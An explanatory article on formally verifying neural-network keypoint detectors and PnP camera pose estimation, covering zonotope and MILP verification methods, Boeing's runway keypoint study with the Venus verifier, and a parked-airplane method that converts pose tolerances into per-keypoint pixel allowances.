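# Formal verification of camera-based keypoint detection and pose estimation for robots

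## What it means to certify a pose estimated from a camera image

Camera-based pose estimation uses an image of an object of known shape to compute the camera's position and orientation relative to that object. This pose consists of six numbers, three for position and three for orientation. *Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) gives a stop sign and the standardised markings of a runway as suitable objects. It also notes that a vehicle might want to rely on its camera alone because other people can interfere with GPS.

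Most current systems use a neural network to read the image, and a small occlusion, some noise or a change of light can cause large errors in the network's output. Testing catches some of these failures. Formal verification is stricter because it requires a proof that the pose error stays within a stated bound for every image in a stated set, including images nobody has tested. Research in this area has focused mostly on image classifiers. Luo and Liu (2026) found in *From Decoupled to Coupled* that formal verification was still largely unexplored for networks that locate points on an object.

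### From an image to six numbers

The usual system works in two stages, using keypoints that an engineer has already chosen on the object and whose 3D coordinates are known. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses 23 keypoints spread over the whole of a parked airplane. In the first stage, a convolutional network takes an image and produces one heatmap per keypoint, a grid of scores in which higher scores mark likelier locations. Training pushes each heatmap towards a smooth bump centred on the true location. At run time, the software estimates each keypoint's 2D image location by taking either the cell with the highest score (the argmax) or the average of the cell positions, weighted by score.

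The second stage involves no learning. It matches the 2D locations with the recorded 3D coordinates and solves for the pose, a computation called Perspective-n-Point (PnP). Some networks skip the keypoints and map an image straight to a pose, but Luo and colleagues regard the two-stage design as more common and more accurate. The two-stage design also suits verification, because the second stage is ordinary geometry and only the first is opaque.

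The geometry starts from the pinhole model, in which light travels in a straight line from a point on the object through the camera's centre to a flat image. Let p be the 3D coordinates of a keypoint on the object. A rotation matrix R and a translation t carry it into the camera's own coordinates:

(X, Y, Z) = R p + t

Z is the depth, the distance along the camera's line of sight. For a camera with focal length f, in pixels, and an image w pixels wide and h pixels high, centred on the line of sight, the point lands at

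u = f X / Z + w/2,  v = f Y / Z + h/2

Dividing by Z makes distant objects look smaller. The model leaves out lens distortion and blur, so a proof based on it applies to a real camera only to the extent that the images have been corrected for those effects.

PnP runs the projection backwards. Write qₖ for the detected image location of keypoint k, and π for the projection just given. The standard objective is

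minimise over R and t:  Σₖ ‖ qₖ − π(R pₖ + t) ‖²

The estimated pose is the one that minimises the total squared pixel distance between the predicted and detected keypoints. Chen, Eaton and Rosen (2026), in *PnP*, show that this is the maximum likelihood estimate if the detection errors are independent Gaussian noise. Luo and colleagues include a scale factor on each detected point in their objective. If that factor is the point's depth, each pixel error is multiplied by depth, so far keypoints count for more. Given the same imperfect keypoints, the two objectives can produce different poses, so a proof about "the PnP pose" has to specify which objective defines that pose.

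The minimisation is difficult, according to Chen and colleagues, because the projection divides by a quantity that depends on the pose and because the set of rotation matrices is not convex. The objective can therefore have several local minima, and a descent solver that starts from a poor first guess may stop at the wrong one. With fewer than six keypoints, there can also be more than one best pose.

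### What one pixel costs

If a camera has a focal length of 250 pixels, a 20 m long marking perpendicular to the line of sight spans 250 × 20 / Z = 5000/Z pixels at a distance of Z metres. That is 50 pixels at 100 m and about 17 at 300 m.

The estimator does the reverse, converting a length of s pixels to a distance of 5000/s metres. If the measured length is wrong by one pixel, the estimate at 100 m becomes 102 m (for 49 pixels) or 98 m (for 51), an error of about 2 m. At 300 m it becomes 319 m or 283 m, an error of about 18 m. The error per pixel is roughly Z²/(fL), where L is the marking's length, so tripling the distance multiplies the error by about nine.

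Sideways position is much less sensitive to keypoint error than distance along the line of sight. A one-pixel shift of the whole marking moves the sideways estimate by Z/f, where Z is the distance to the marking and f is the focal length in pixels. This is 0.4 m at 100 m and 1.2 m at 300 m. A bound on keypoint error is most likely to be too loose to be useful for distance along the line of sight.

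Even a good detector can get the length wrong by one pixel. If the software reports whole-pixel coordinates, rounding alone can move each end of the marking by half a pixel. More keypoints help when their errors are independent, because the errors partly cancel. A worst-case proof can include this cancellation only if the verifier can show that the errors don't all shift the estimate in the same direction.

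### Sets of images and sets of outputs

Every proof of this kind begins with a perturbation set, the set of input images the guarantee covers. The most common choice is the set of all images made by changing each pixel of one photograph independently by up to some ε. This set is mathematically convenient but poorly describes how camera images change in practice. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives the example of a handwritten 7 with one small bright dot added. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the dot changes its pixels by the full 1, so an ε large enough to include the dot also includes the all-black and all-white images, neither of which is a 7.

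Luo and colleagues instead cover every weighted average of the original photograph and several altered versions of it (darker, foggier, with motion blur). This handles lighting and weather reasonably well but leaves out camera movement, because the average of two photographs from different viewpoints shows two faint airplanes, and no real camera position produces that picture.

The reachable set N(𝒳) is the set of all outputs that a network N gives for inputs in a perturbation set 𝒳. The goal is to prove that N(𝒳) lies inside a set 𝒴 of acceptable outputs. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, describe a verification tool built around this formulation at the research agency CEA. They note that computing the reachable set exactly is NP-complete for networks whose only non-linear operation is the ReLU (defined below), which makes it impractical for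 large networks. So PyRAT, like most such tools, computes an over-approximation, a set that contains the true reachable set and may be larger.

If the larger set fits inside 𝒴, so does the true set. The method in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) relies on this step. If the larger set extends outside 𝒴, we can't tell whether the true set does too, because the part outside may contain real failures or only outputs the network never produces.

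A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it certifies every true one. Each is trivial to achieve alone, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "certified" is complete. PyRAT returns true, false (with a counterexample), unknown, or timeout. On ReLU networks it is complete if the user lets it keep splitting the problem into smaller cases for as long as it needs, but in practice time is limited. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that complete verifiers scale badly because their running time grows exponentially, while incomplete ones lose so much precision on deep networks that they often fail to prove true properties.

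Soundness also depends on how the proofs model arithmetic. They treat a network as a function on real numbers, whereas a computer rounds its results. Lemesle and colleagues account for this by rounding every operation in the pessimistic direction, but this mode works only on a CPU, so running the analysis on a GPU for speed removes the protection.

### Intervals, zonotopes and the ReLU

The simplest over-approximation keeps a lower and an upper bound for every quantity in the network. This takes little compute, but the bounds quickly become too loose. For example, if x lies in [-1, 1], interval arithmetic computes x − x as [-1, 1] − [-1, 1] = [-2, 2], although the answer is always 0, because the intervals don't record that both terms are the same number. This problem occurs throughout a neural network, since each pixel feeds many neurons and later layers add and subtract their outputs.

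A zonotope keeps the record. It describes each quantity as a centre plus a sum of generators, each multiplied by an unknown coefficient between -1 and 1:

x = c + g₁ε₁ + g₂ε₂ + … + gₘεₘ,  with every εⱼ in [-1, 1]

Different quantities can share the same ε. For x in [-1, 1] we have x = ε₁, so x − x = ε₁ − ε₁ = 0, the exact answer. Multiplication by weights and addition are also exact, since they can be applied directly to the centre and the generators. The plain bounds are the centre plus or minus the sum of the generators' absolute values.

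An example from Lemesle and colleagues fits heatmaps well, if one reads its two quantities as the scores of two cells:

y₀ = −2 + 3ε₀ + 2ε₁,  y₁ = ε₀ + 2ε₁

Bounded separately, y₀ lies in [-7, 3] and y₁ in [-3, 3]. These intervals overlap, so they don't show which cell has the larger value. But y₀ − y₁ = −2 + 2ε₀, which lies in [-4, 0], so y₀ never exceeds y₁. To prove that the peak of a heatmap doesn't move, a verifier has to prove this kind of inequality between the peak cell and every other cell in the grid.

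The non-linear steps are harder to handle. The most common is the ReLU, defined as ReLU(x) = max(x, 0). If the verifier's bounds on x exclude negative values, the ReLU changes nothing, and if they exclude positive values, the output is 0. Both cases are exact. When x ranges from a negative l to a positive u, the graph bends at 0, so no zonotope can match it exactly. The standard method is to enclose the graph between two parallel lines, y = λx below and y = λx + u(1 − λ) above, with slope λ = u/(u − l).

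For x in [-1, 1] the slope is 0.5, and the lines are 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5. This gives

ReLU(x) = 0.5x + 0.25, plus or minus 0.25

or, as *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* writes it in generators, 0.25 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.25ε₂. The true graph touches the upper line at x = −1 and x = 1 and the lower line at x = 0. Everything else in the band is slack. At x = 0, for instance, the band allows any output up to 0.5 where the network gives exactly 0.

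For the ReLU output alone, the zonotope gives a range of [-0.5, 1], which is looser than the correct [0, 1] from plain intervals. But the zonotope can give tighter bounds in later layers. For example, the true range of ReLU(x) − x is [0, 1]. Intervals give [0, 1] − [-1, 1] = [-1, 2], while the zonotope gives 0.25 − 0.5ε₁ + 0.25ε₂, which has a range of [-0.5, 1], half the width. PyRAT computes both kinds of bound and intersects them.

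*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) explains that each unstable ReLU adds a generator. Every later operation takes more computation as the number of generators grows. Tools merge some generators to save time, which keeps the result sound but makes it looser. Users can recover precision by splitting the ReLU's input range. If [-1, 1] is split at zero, the ReLU becomes exact on both halves, but each half needs its own analysis. With n unstable neurons there may be 2ⁿ combinations to analyze, which is why complete verifiers have exponential running time. Another way to gain precision is to use richer shapes, such as polynomial zonotopes, which also allow products of the coefficients and can therefore represent the product of two uncertain quantities exactly.

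According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, by 2021 such techniques had handled networks with up to a million neurons and more than thirty layers. But nearly all of that work concerned per-pixel noise on image classifiers, and certifying a pose estimator requires proving a different kind of property.

### A tolerance in place of a match

For a classifier, the label largely determines the acceptable set 𝒴, so nobody has to choose a numerical tolerance. For an image labeled "airplane", the property holds if "airplane" keeps the highest score across the perturbation set.

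Slightly brightening an image may move an averaged keypoint by a hundredth of a pixel. A property that required exactly the same output would therefore fail almost everywhere, over changes too small to matter to a pilot. Someone has to decide how much movement is acceptable for the task. Luo and colleagues ask the user for six limits, one for each axis of rotation and translation, and give 1 m as an example of a translation limit.

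Keypoint errors are measured in pixels and pose limits in metres, and the conversion between them changes from scene to scene. For the same 20 m marking, a 5 m limit on distance error allows the measured length to be off by about 2.4 pixels at 100 m, but only about 0.27 pixels at 300 m. A detector that reports whole pixels cannot meet the limit at 300 m from this marking alone, because the closest lengths it can report are 16 and 17 pixels, which correspond to 312 m and 294 m. The pose would miss its limit even if a verifier proved the detector perfectly robust to noise. With a full set of keypoints, the conversion requires a sensitivity analysis of PnP, which approximates how the pose changes when each keypoint moves slightly.

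The tolerance also needs a reference point. Lemesle and colleagues define local robustness by comparing the network's output on a perturbed image with its output on the original image. This measures stability, so a detector can satisfy it while being consistently wrong. Luo and colleagues compare the perturbed pose with the pose that PnP computes from hand-labelled or otherwise known keypoint locations. This is the better property for a robot because it bounds the error itself, not just the change caused by the perturbation, but it requires a label for the image.

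### One image at a time

Nearly all of these proofs are local. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) defines a local proof as one that covers only the inputs within a given radius of a reference input, where the user chooses both the radius and the reference input.

A very small camera movement can produce an image outside the perturbation set. Suppose white paint has brightness 0.9 and the asphalt around it 0.2, and the camera turns just enough to shift the image by one pixel, which is about a quarter of a degree at a focal length of 250 pixels. Pixels along one edge of each marking jump from 0.2 to 0.9, and those along the other edge drop by as much. A person would struggle to tell the two images apart, but the shifted one is far outside a perturbation set that allows each pixel to change by 0.02, so the next frame of the video needs its own proof.

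Researchers attempt the proof on many test images and report the verified rate, which is the share of eligible test images for which the verifier proves the property. They often also report an empirical rate, the share for which random sampling from the perturbation set finds no violation. The empirical rate is an upper limit on the verified rate, because a violation found by sampling rules out a proof. The gap between the two rates combines slack in the verifier with real failures that the sampling missed, and the rates alone don't show how much each contributes. A verified rate of 90% on 200 eligible test images means that the property is proved for 180 small regions, one per image. Extending that result to images the camera will capture in the future is an ordinary statistical inference, and its reliability depends on how the test images were chosen.

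Running the verifier on each live image only partly solves this problem, because live images have no labels and so the verifier can prove only stability. Ladner and colleagues instead use the image and the known geometry of the object to compute a certified pose set, a set of poses proved to contain the true one as long as the noise in the image stays within a stated budget. This method needs no label, but its guarantee depends on the budget being correct.

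Global robustness is the more ambitious alternative. Both inputs being compared are free to vary, so the proof covers pairs of nearby inputs everywhere in the input space. It is still only a claim about stability, and it includes many images of static that no camera will record. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) restricts the claim to meaningful inputs, which it describes with a probabilistic program, and then estimates robustness over that region from samples. Its title uses "certifying" for this estimate, while other papers use the word in their titles for proofs about every point of a set.

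### Four meanings of "certified"

In the sense used so far, a certificate is a worst-case proof that the error is within the tolerance for every image in the perturbation set. It involves no probabilities, so one image in the set that exceeds the tolerance makes the claim false, however unlikely that image is. The guarantee can still fail in practice if the set leaves out something that happens to the camera, or if the camera or the arithmetic is modeled incorrectly.

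Statistical guarantees allow failures but limit how often they occur. Li and colleagues work in the framework of PAC ("probably approximately correct") verification, where a guarantee consists of a limit on the failure rate and a level of confidence in that limit. If 3,000 independent random images all pass a test, the failure rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Coverage guarantees are similar, but the method outputs a region instead of a point, and the region contains the true answer for, say, 90% of new images. Statistical guarantees have the large advantage that they can cover kinds of variation nobody knows how to write down as a set, but they hold only for images drawn the way the sample was drawn. A detector with 90% coverage over a year of landings might have much lower coverage on foggy mornings.

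Another kind of certificate proves that an optimiser has found the best solution. PnP has many local minima, and Chen and colleagues built a solver that can prove it has reached the global minimum. They rewrite the problem so that everything in it is a quadratic function of one long vector x, then replace the matrix xxᵀ with a general matrix that has no negative eigenvalues. The new problem is convex, so a solver can find its global minimum reliably. If the solution matrix has rank one, it factors back into a vector x, and that vector is a global minimum of the original problem. They prove that this works when the noise is moderate, and their solver runs at more than 10 poses a second. Related methods check a pose that another solver has found; *Advances in Global Solvers for 3D Vision* (2026) surveys both kinds.

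Chen and colleagues call the result a "provably correct camera pose", but the pose is correct only for the keypoints the solver received. Suppose a flat target faces the camera squarely at 300 m, and the detector places every keypoint 6% too close to the centre of the image. A pose 319 m away fits those keypoints with zero error in every term of the objective, so the optimality certificate is valid even though the distance is wrong by 19 m. A better solver would not help, because the error comes from the network, which is what worst-case verification examines. Certifying both the network and the solver's result can be useful, since a proof about the network does little good if the solver then stops at a local minimum that is not the global one.

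Finally, "certified" can mean approved by a regulator, which is how most people outside the field will understand the word when it describes an aircraft part. An authority examines a product and permits it for a stated use. Lemesle and colleagues recall that conventional software for critical systems already had to go through formal verification, certification or both before machine learning was widely used. A theorem about a network can be part of the evidence for approval, but the regulator approves a whole system, including its sensors, computers and operators.

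## Boeing's runway keypoint network and the Venus verifier (2023)

Boeing built a prototype landing system in which a neural network finds known points on the runway in a camera image and PnP computes the aircraft's pose from them. In *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation* (2023), Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues tried to prove that small changes to the image do not move the points the network detects. The team came from Imperial College London, the London company Safe Intelligence and Boeing, and DARPA, the US defence research agency, provided some of the funding. As far as they knew, nobody had verified a network of this type and size before.

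### The network

The system looks for 16 keypoints: the four corners of the runway, four points on the threshold marking and eight on the touchdown markings. The camera takes images of 4000 × 3096 pixels, which the software shrinks to 112 × 112 and converts to greyscale. Each pixel of the small image covers about 36 × 28 pixels of the original.

The network is a U-Net, which first shrinks an image with convolutions and max-pooling (keeping only the largest value in each small block) and then enlarges it with transposed convolutions. Skip connections copy results from the first half into the second, so the later layers can use fine detail that the shrinking removed. Boeing's version has 75 layers, about 2 million trainable parameters and about 1.6 million non-linear elements. For comparison, Kouvaros and colleagues cite earlier verification work on segmentation networks with 22 layers and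 images of at most 64 × 84 pixels.

The output is one 112 × 112 heatmap per keypoint, and the software takes the highest-scoring cell as the keypoint's location.

### No keypoint may move

Let f be the network, x₀ the original image and keyᵢ the location read from heatmap i. The property to prove is that, for every image x in the perturbation set,

keyᵢ(f(x)) = keyᵢ(f(x₀))  for i = 1, …, 16

In each heatmap, the original peak must keep a higher score than 12,543 other cells. This gives about 200,000 inequalities per image, each of the form "peak score minus other score is positive".

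This is the classifier's property from the previous section, with pixels in place of labels, and it doesn't allow the keypoint to move at all. If a runway corner falls almost exactly on the border between two cells, their scores might be 0.8001 and 0.8000. A tiny change to the image can then reverse the order and move the keypoint by one cell, which counts as a failure just as a jump to the other side of the image would. Kouvaros and colleagues don't report how far the keypoints moved in their counterexamples, so their failure counts may mix harmless shifts with serious errors.

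Luo and Liu criticise this approach for checking each keypoint independently, which they say makes the results conservative. This matters mainly when the specification lets some keypoints move further if others move less. It matters little when no movement is allowed, because all 16 keypoints stay in place if and only if each one does.

### How Venus bounds and searches

The Imperial College group developed Venus, a verifier for ReLU networks. For each inequality, Venus tries to show that the difference between the two scores cannot reach zero anywhere in the perturbation set.

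Venus first uses symbolic interval arithmetic to compute a lower and an upper bound on every neuron's value, each a linear expression in the input pixels. Like a zonotope, these expressions record which quantities depend on the same pixels. If the resulting lower bound on the score difference is positive, the inequality holds and Venus does not need to search.

Otherwise Venus picks a ReLU whose input could have either sign, splits the problem at zero and bounds each half again. It keeps splitting until the search tree reaches a limit set by the user. It then passes whatever remains unresolved to Gurobi, a commercial solver, as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

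Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis*, give the encoding. Let z be the input of a ReLU, with bounds l < 0 < u, let y be its output, and let δ be a variable that must be 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ uδ,  y ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

The second and fourth constraints force y = z when δ = 1, and the first and third force y = 0 when δ = 0. The encoding is therefore exact, unlike a zonotope's band of parallel lines. The solver searches for a counterexample, which is an input that satisfies all the constraints but violates the property. If it shows that none exists, the property holds.

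Venus looks for dependencies between neurons to reduce the number of on/off combinations the solver has to try. In an example from Botoeva and colleagues, neuron A has an output in [0, 2], neuron B has an output in [0, 1], and neuron C receives A − B, which lies in [-1, 2], so C could be on or off. But if B is off, C receives A alone, which is never negative, so C must be on. The solver can therefore skip one of the four on/off combinations of B and C, the one in which both are off.

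The Boeing study extended the version of Venus that Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2021) built in *Towards Scalable Complete Verification of Relu Neural Networks via Dependency-based Branching*. It splits first on the neuron whose state fixes the states of the most other neurons. They proved the method sound and complete but tested it only on fully connected networks, the largest of which had 1,536 ReLUs. Boeing's U-Net has about a thousand times as many non-linear elements.

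### What the U-Net required

Venus originally supported only networks in which each layer feeds just the next one. In a U-Net, skip connections give layers in the second half input from two earlier layers. Kouvaros and colleagues therefore had to rewrite both the bounding code and the MILP encoding to accept layers connected in any order, which they describe as a complete overhaul.

The network's individual operations are less of an obstacle than the way they are connected. Convolution, transposed convolution and concatenation are linear, as is batch normalisation in a trained network, where it scales and shifts values by fixed amounts. Max-pooling can be written with ReLUs, since max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a). An exact encoding of the whole network is therefore possible in principle.

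The other difficulty was size, because the most precise bounding method in Venus was too slow to run on every neuron. The team therefore added two looser, faster methods and ran those first. If either one shows that a ReLU's input never changes sign, Venus does not need to run the precise method on that neuron.

### What Venus proved

Kouvaros and colleagues tested three kinds of change on 20 randomly selected images. White noise may alter each pixel independently by up to ε. A brightness change adds the same number α to every pixel. They write the image after a contrast change as α · x₀ with α close to zero, which would make it almost black. No network could find the same 16 keypoints in a black image, so the results make sense only if the factor is 1 + α, which the table below assumes.

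They don't give the scale of the pixel values either. The third column shows the largest possible change converted to grey levels, the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary 8-bit image, assuming the usual scale from 0 to 1.

| Change | Range of α, or ε | Largest change in grey levels | Proved | Counterexample | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±0.00005 | 0.013 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness | ±0.0005 | 0.13 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
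| Brightness | ±0.05 | 13 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Contrast | ±0.0005 | 0.13 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast | ±0.005 | 1.3 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast | ±0.05 | 13 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| White noise | 10⁻¹³ | 0.00000000003 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| White noise | 10⁻⁸ | 0.000003 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| White noise | 0.001 | 0.26 | 0 | 8 | 12 |

The verified rate is 80% at the widest brightness range and 90% at the widest contrast range. These rates are rough because they come from only 20 images. The 80% rate, or 16 of 20 images, has a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 94%.

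Venus settled 168 of the 180 problems within the three-hour limit for each problem, on a desktop computer with a 12-core processor and 128 GB of memory. Kouvaros and colleagues give no other running times, but an earlier Boeing study gives a rough idea of the scale. *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain* (Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues, 2021) used Venus to check a classifier with about 100,000 neurons on larger colour images. At a noise level of 0.0001, Venus verified all 20 images, taking about 42 minutes per proof on average. At 0.001, it verified 6 images, found counterexamples for 2 and ran out of time on 12.

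Brightness changes are much easier to verify than noise because they have only one unknown, α, whereas white noise on a 112 × 112 image has 12,544 independent unknowns. As α varies, the image moves along a straight line. Kouvaros and Lomuscio had already argued in *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems* (2018) that noise-based definitions of robustness cannot capture photometric changes such as brightness. A noise set with ε = 0.05 contains every brightness change up to 0.05, but it also contains a vast number of speckled images. A network that fails on one of those may still handle every brightness change correctly.

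The team also tried noise confined to small rectangles around the keypoints. With rectangles of size 2 and ε = 0.01, they verified every image, whereas with noise on the whole image they verified none even at a tenth of that ε. If "size" means side length, at most 64 of the 12,544 pixels could change. With rectangles of size 64, they verified none. A change of 0.01 is only 2.6 grey levels, so these tests cover a slightly noisy patch but not an object that hides a marking.

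### How slight the perturbations were

Luo and colleagues object that this work is "limited to very slight perturbations" and leaves out realistic variation. The table's white-noise results fully support this objection. At ε = 10⁻⁸, the permitted change is about 1/400,000 of one grey level, so the perturbation set contains only one 8-bit image of 112 × 112 pixels, the original.

Shrinking the photograph allows finer steps, but they are still too large. If the software averages each block of about 990 pixels, changing one greyscale pixel of the original by one level changes the average by about 0.000004, which is 400 times the permitted amount.

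Changes this small can also be lost to rounding in computer arithmetic. In single precision, neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so adding 10⁻⁸ to a pixel value of 0.7 leaves the stored number unchanged. Few verifiers rigorously account for rounding, according to *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, and using a MILP solver may compromise soundness. Kouvaros and colleagues don't discuss rounding. It matters little for the ±0.05 results, but a proof about a change of 10⁻¹³ can't be relied on unless it accounts for rounding.

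The next noise level they report is 0.001, 100,000 times larger, where the verified rate is zero. The true limit lies in between, and the 12 timeouts mean that some images may be robust even at 0.001. For comparison, Botoeva and colleagues used ε = 0.05 on handwritten digits and 0.01 on small colour photographs, with much smaller networks.

The objection is weaker for brightness and contrast. A shift of 13 grey levels is visible, and Venus proved that it moves no keypoint in 16 of the 20 images. The shift is still small for an outdoor camera. On a linear brightness scale, 5% is about a fifth of the one-third-stop step photographers commonly use to adjust exposure. None of the three changes resembles fog, a shadow across the runway, motion blur or a different viewpoint.

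The brightness failures are arguably the most useful result, because a camera can produce a uniform shift in brightness. Two images failed within ±0.0005, about an eighth of a grey level. The noise counterexamples are harder to interpret, since a solver searched for those patterns and random sensor noise might almost never produce them. Kouvaros and colleagues conclude that the network is likely to cause errors in PnP during deployment, because many counterexamples look identical to the original image. That conclusion goes further than their evidence, which includes neither the frequency of such images nor the size of the resulting pose errors.

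Later work on segmentation allowed larger image changes but gave weaker guarantees. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) gives only probabilistic guarantees for a street-scene network under changes of 5 grey levels to 1% or 6% of the pixels.

### Why no bound on the pose error follows

Kouvaros and colleagues verified only the network, not the PnP step. If a proof shows that all 16 keypoints stay in the same cells, a deterministic PnP solver receives the same input and returns the same pose. The proof therefore establishes that the pose estimate is stable, but not that it is correct. If the proof fails, nothing can be concluded about the pose, because the team did not calculate how many metres a moved keypoint would shift the estimated position.

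This gap matters because the image resolution is low. Suppose the camera has a 60-degree field of view, which gives a focal length of about 97 pixels in the 112-pixel image. A runway 45 m wide then spans 4.4 pixels at a distance of 1 km. The detector reports whole pixels, so it can measure the width as 4 or 5 pixels, which correspond to distances of 1,091 m and 873 m. The other keypoints would help PnP narrow this down, but proving that no keypoint moves would not reduce the rounding error.

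In an interview published by his research group, SAIL (*Paper on verification of key point detection accepted at KR2023*), Kouvaros named more realistic image changes and specifications for the whole system as future work. Later work added pose tolerances and object occlusions, starting with Luo and colleagues' study of a parked airplane.

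## A parked airplane: from pose tolerance to keypoint tolerance (2024-2025)

The Boeing runway study analyzed keypoints but not the resulting pose. Luo and colleagues start with the user's limit on pose error and convert it into a pixel allowance for each keypoint. They then use a verifier to try to prove that the network keeps every keypoint within its allowance.

Six of the nine authors worked at Carnegie Mellon University and three at Boeing, which supported the work. They released the study in 2024. *ACM Transactions on Cyber-Physical Systems* published it in 2025, according to co-author Simin Liu's Carnegie Mellon profile page. To the researchers' knowledge, nobody had previously certified a keypoint-based pose estimator on a real-world task of this size.

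### The airplane and the two networks

The camera points down at a parked airplane, and the software estimates the airplane's pose relative to the camera. The dataset has 7,320 colour images of 1920 × 1200 pixels. Luo and colleagues illustrate the 23 keypoints on a 3D model of a Boeing 777-300ER, an airliner about 74 m long.

Luo and colleagues tested two networks. The small one is a convolutional network with 39 layers and about 657,000 parameters. Its input is 64 × 64 pixels, so each input pixel covers about 30 × 19 pixels of the original image. The large one is a ResNet-18, a standard design in which blocks of layers add their input back to their output, with 84 layers, about 12 million parameters and an input of 256 × 256 pixels. They describe it as roughly an order of magnitude larger than the networks in earlier work. Nearly all the published results come from the small network.

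Both networks produce a grid of raw scores for each keypoint. The software then applies a softmax, which replaces each score z with eᶻ divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores in the grid. The results are positive and add up to 1, and the software reads the keypoint's location from them. Exponentials are hard to bound tightly, so the verified version of the network omits the softmax and ends in a simpler operation.

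### Blends of images

The perturbation set starts from one unaltered image, the seed X₀, and n altered versions of it, X₁ to Xₙ. It contains every weighted average of them:

X = ω₀X₀ + ω₁X₁ + … + ωₙXₙ,  with every ωᵢ ≥ 0 and ω₀ + … + ωₙ = 1

This is the convex hull of the images. The user can make the altered versions with a simulator, an image generator or ordinary editing software. Luo and colleagues considered having a generative network produce the perturbations and having the verifier analyse both networks together. They rejected this approach because the result would depend on the generator's quality and users would find it hard to control what the generator changes.

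Like a brightness change, a hull has very few unknowns. Four altered images give four free weights, so the hull can include large changes to the image and still be small enough to analyse.

For the main test, the team took 200 seed images and collected 40 pictures of people, vehicles and other things found at airports. They made 20 altered copies of each seed, 4,000 in total, by pasting one object at a random place on each copy. In 893 of these, the object overlaps the airplane. Each object is at most 150 pixels across, which shrinks to about 5 × 8 pixels at the input of the small network. Each hull combines a seed with two, three or four of its altered copies, using either only overlapping objects or only non-overlapping ones.

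Most images in such a hull are not realistic. If one altered image has a truck by the left wing and another has a person by the tail, their average shows a half-transparent truck and a half-transparent person. The hull does not contain a scene in which both are solid, because the two images' weights cannot both be 1. It also does not contain an image with the truck two metres further along. A proof covers only the objects the team pasted, in the places where they pasted them, and all the mixtures of those images.

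The method is better suited to changes in brightness and contrast. For brightness, the altered images are the seed with b grey levels added and with b subtracted, and every smaller shift lies on the line between them. This holds exactly except where pixels reach pure black or white. Luo and colleagues also propose hulls for weather, motion blur and dust on the lens, but test none of these in their experiments. They acknowledge that hulls don't cover moving objects or camera movement.

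### From metres to pixels

The next step is to find out how the pose responds when keypoints move. Let ξ be the six numbers of the pose, v the 46 image coordinates of the 23 keypoints, and G(ξ, v) the error that PnP minimises. At the minimum, the derivative of G with respect to ξ is zero. If the keypoints move by a small δv, the minimum moves by some δξ to a point where the derivative is zero again. To first order, this means

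G_ξξ δξ + G_ξv δv = 0,  so  δξ = M δv  with  M = −(G_ξξ)⁻¹ G_ξv

The subscripts stand for second derivatives. M has 6 rows and 46 columns, and each entry is the change in one pose parameter per pixel of movement in one keypoint coordinate. The formula requires G_ξξ to be invertible, and M must be recalculated for each image because it depends on the pose. Luo and colleagues use a slightly larger system of equations that also gives the change in the minimum value of G, but the pose part is the same.

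The basic pose tolerance is 10° around each axis, 4 m in each of the two sideways directions and 20 m along the line of sight. (Luo and Liu later gave the unit as metres.) A factor α scales all six limits, so α = 1.5 allows 15°, 6 m and 30 m. If εᵢ is the limit on pose number i, the keypoint errors have to satisfy

|Mᵢ₁δv₁ + Mᵢ₂δv₂ + … + Mᵢ,₄₆δv₄₆| ≤ εᵢ  for i = 1, …, 6

These inequalities describe a polytope, a region with flat sides, in the 46-dimensional space of keypoint errors.

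The 20 m marking from the first section, seen from 100 m, makes a small example. One pixel of length is worth about 2 m of distance there, and one pixel of average shift is worth 0.4 m sideways. Let the left end move by e₁ pixels and the right end by e₂, counting movement to the right as positive. With limits of 20 m and 4 m, the conditions are

|e₂ − e₁| ≤ 10  and  |e₁ + e₂| ≤ 20

How far one end of the marking may move depends on how the other end moves. If both ends move 8 pixels to the right, the marking's length stays the same and the sideways error is 3.2 m, which is acceptable. If the left end moves 8 pixels to the right and the right end moves 8 pixels to the left, the marking shrinks by 16 pixels and the distance error is far too large.

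### A separate allowance for each keypoint

Luo and colleagues wanted to use existing verifiers, which could not handle conditions that link several keypoints, so they looked for the largest box inside the polytope. A box gives each coordinate a fixed tolerance dⱼ, independent of the other coordinates.

Within a box, the marking's length changes most when its two ends move in opposite directions, by d₁ + d₂. This sum may not exceed 10, so the best choice is 5 pixels for each end. The box has an area of 100 square pixels, compared with 400 for the polytope. Under the box, the harmless shift of both ends by 8 pixels counts as a violation.

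The general condition assumes that all 46 errors push the pose in the same direction:

κ (|Mᵢ₁|d₁ + |Mᵢ₂|d₂ + … + |Mᵢ,₄₆|d₄₆) ≤ εᵢ  for i = 1, …, 6

An optimiser chooses the allowances, in whole pixels, to maximise the product of all 46 plus 5Δ, where Δ is a variable that no allowance may fall below. The product favours a large box, and the extra term keeps the optimiser from giving one keypoint a very small allowance to enlarge the others. In a test on 3,000 images, most keypoints received similar allowances, but two placed symmetrically on either side of the fuselage had larger horizontal allowances, and two on the airplane's centre line had larger vertical ones.

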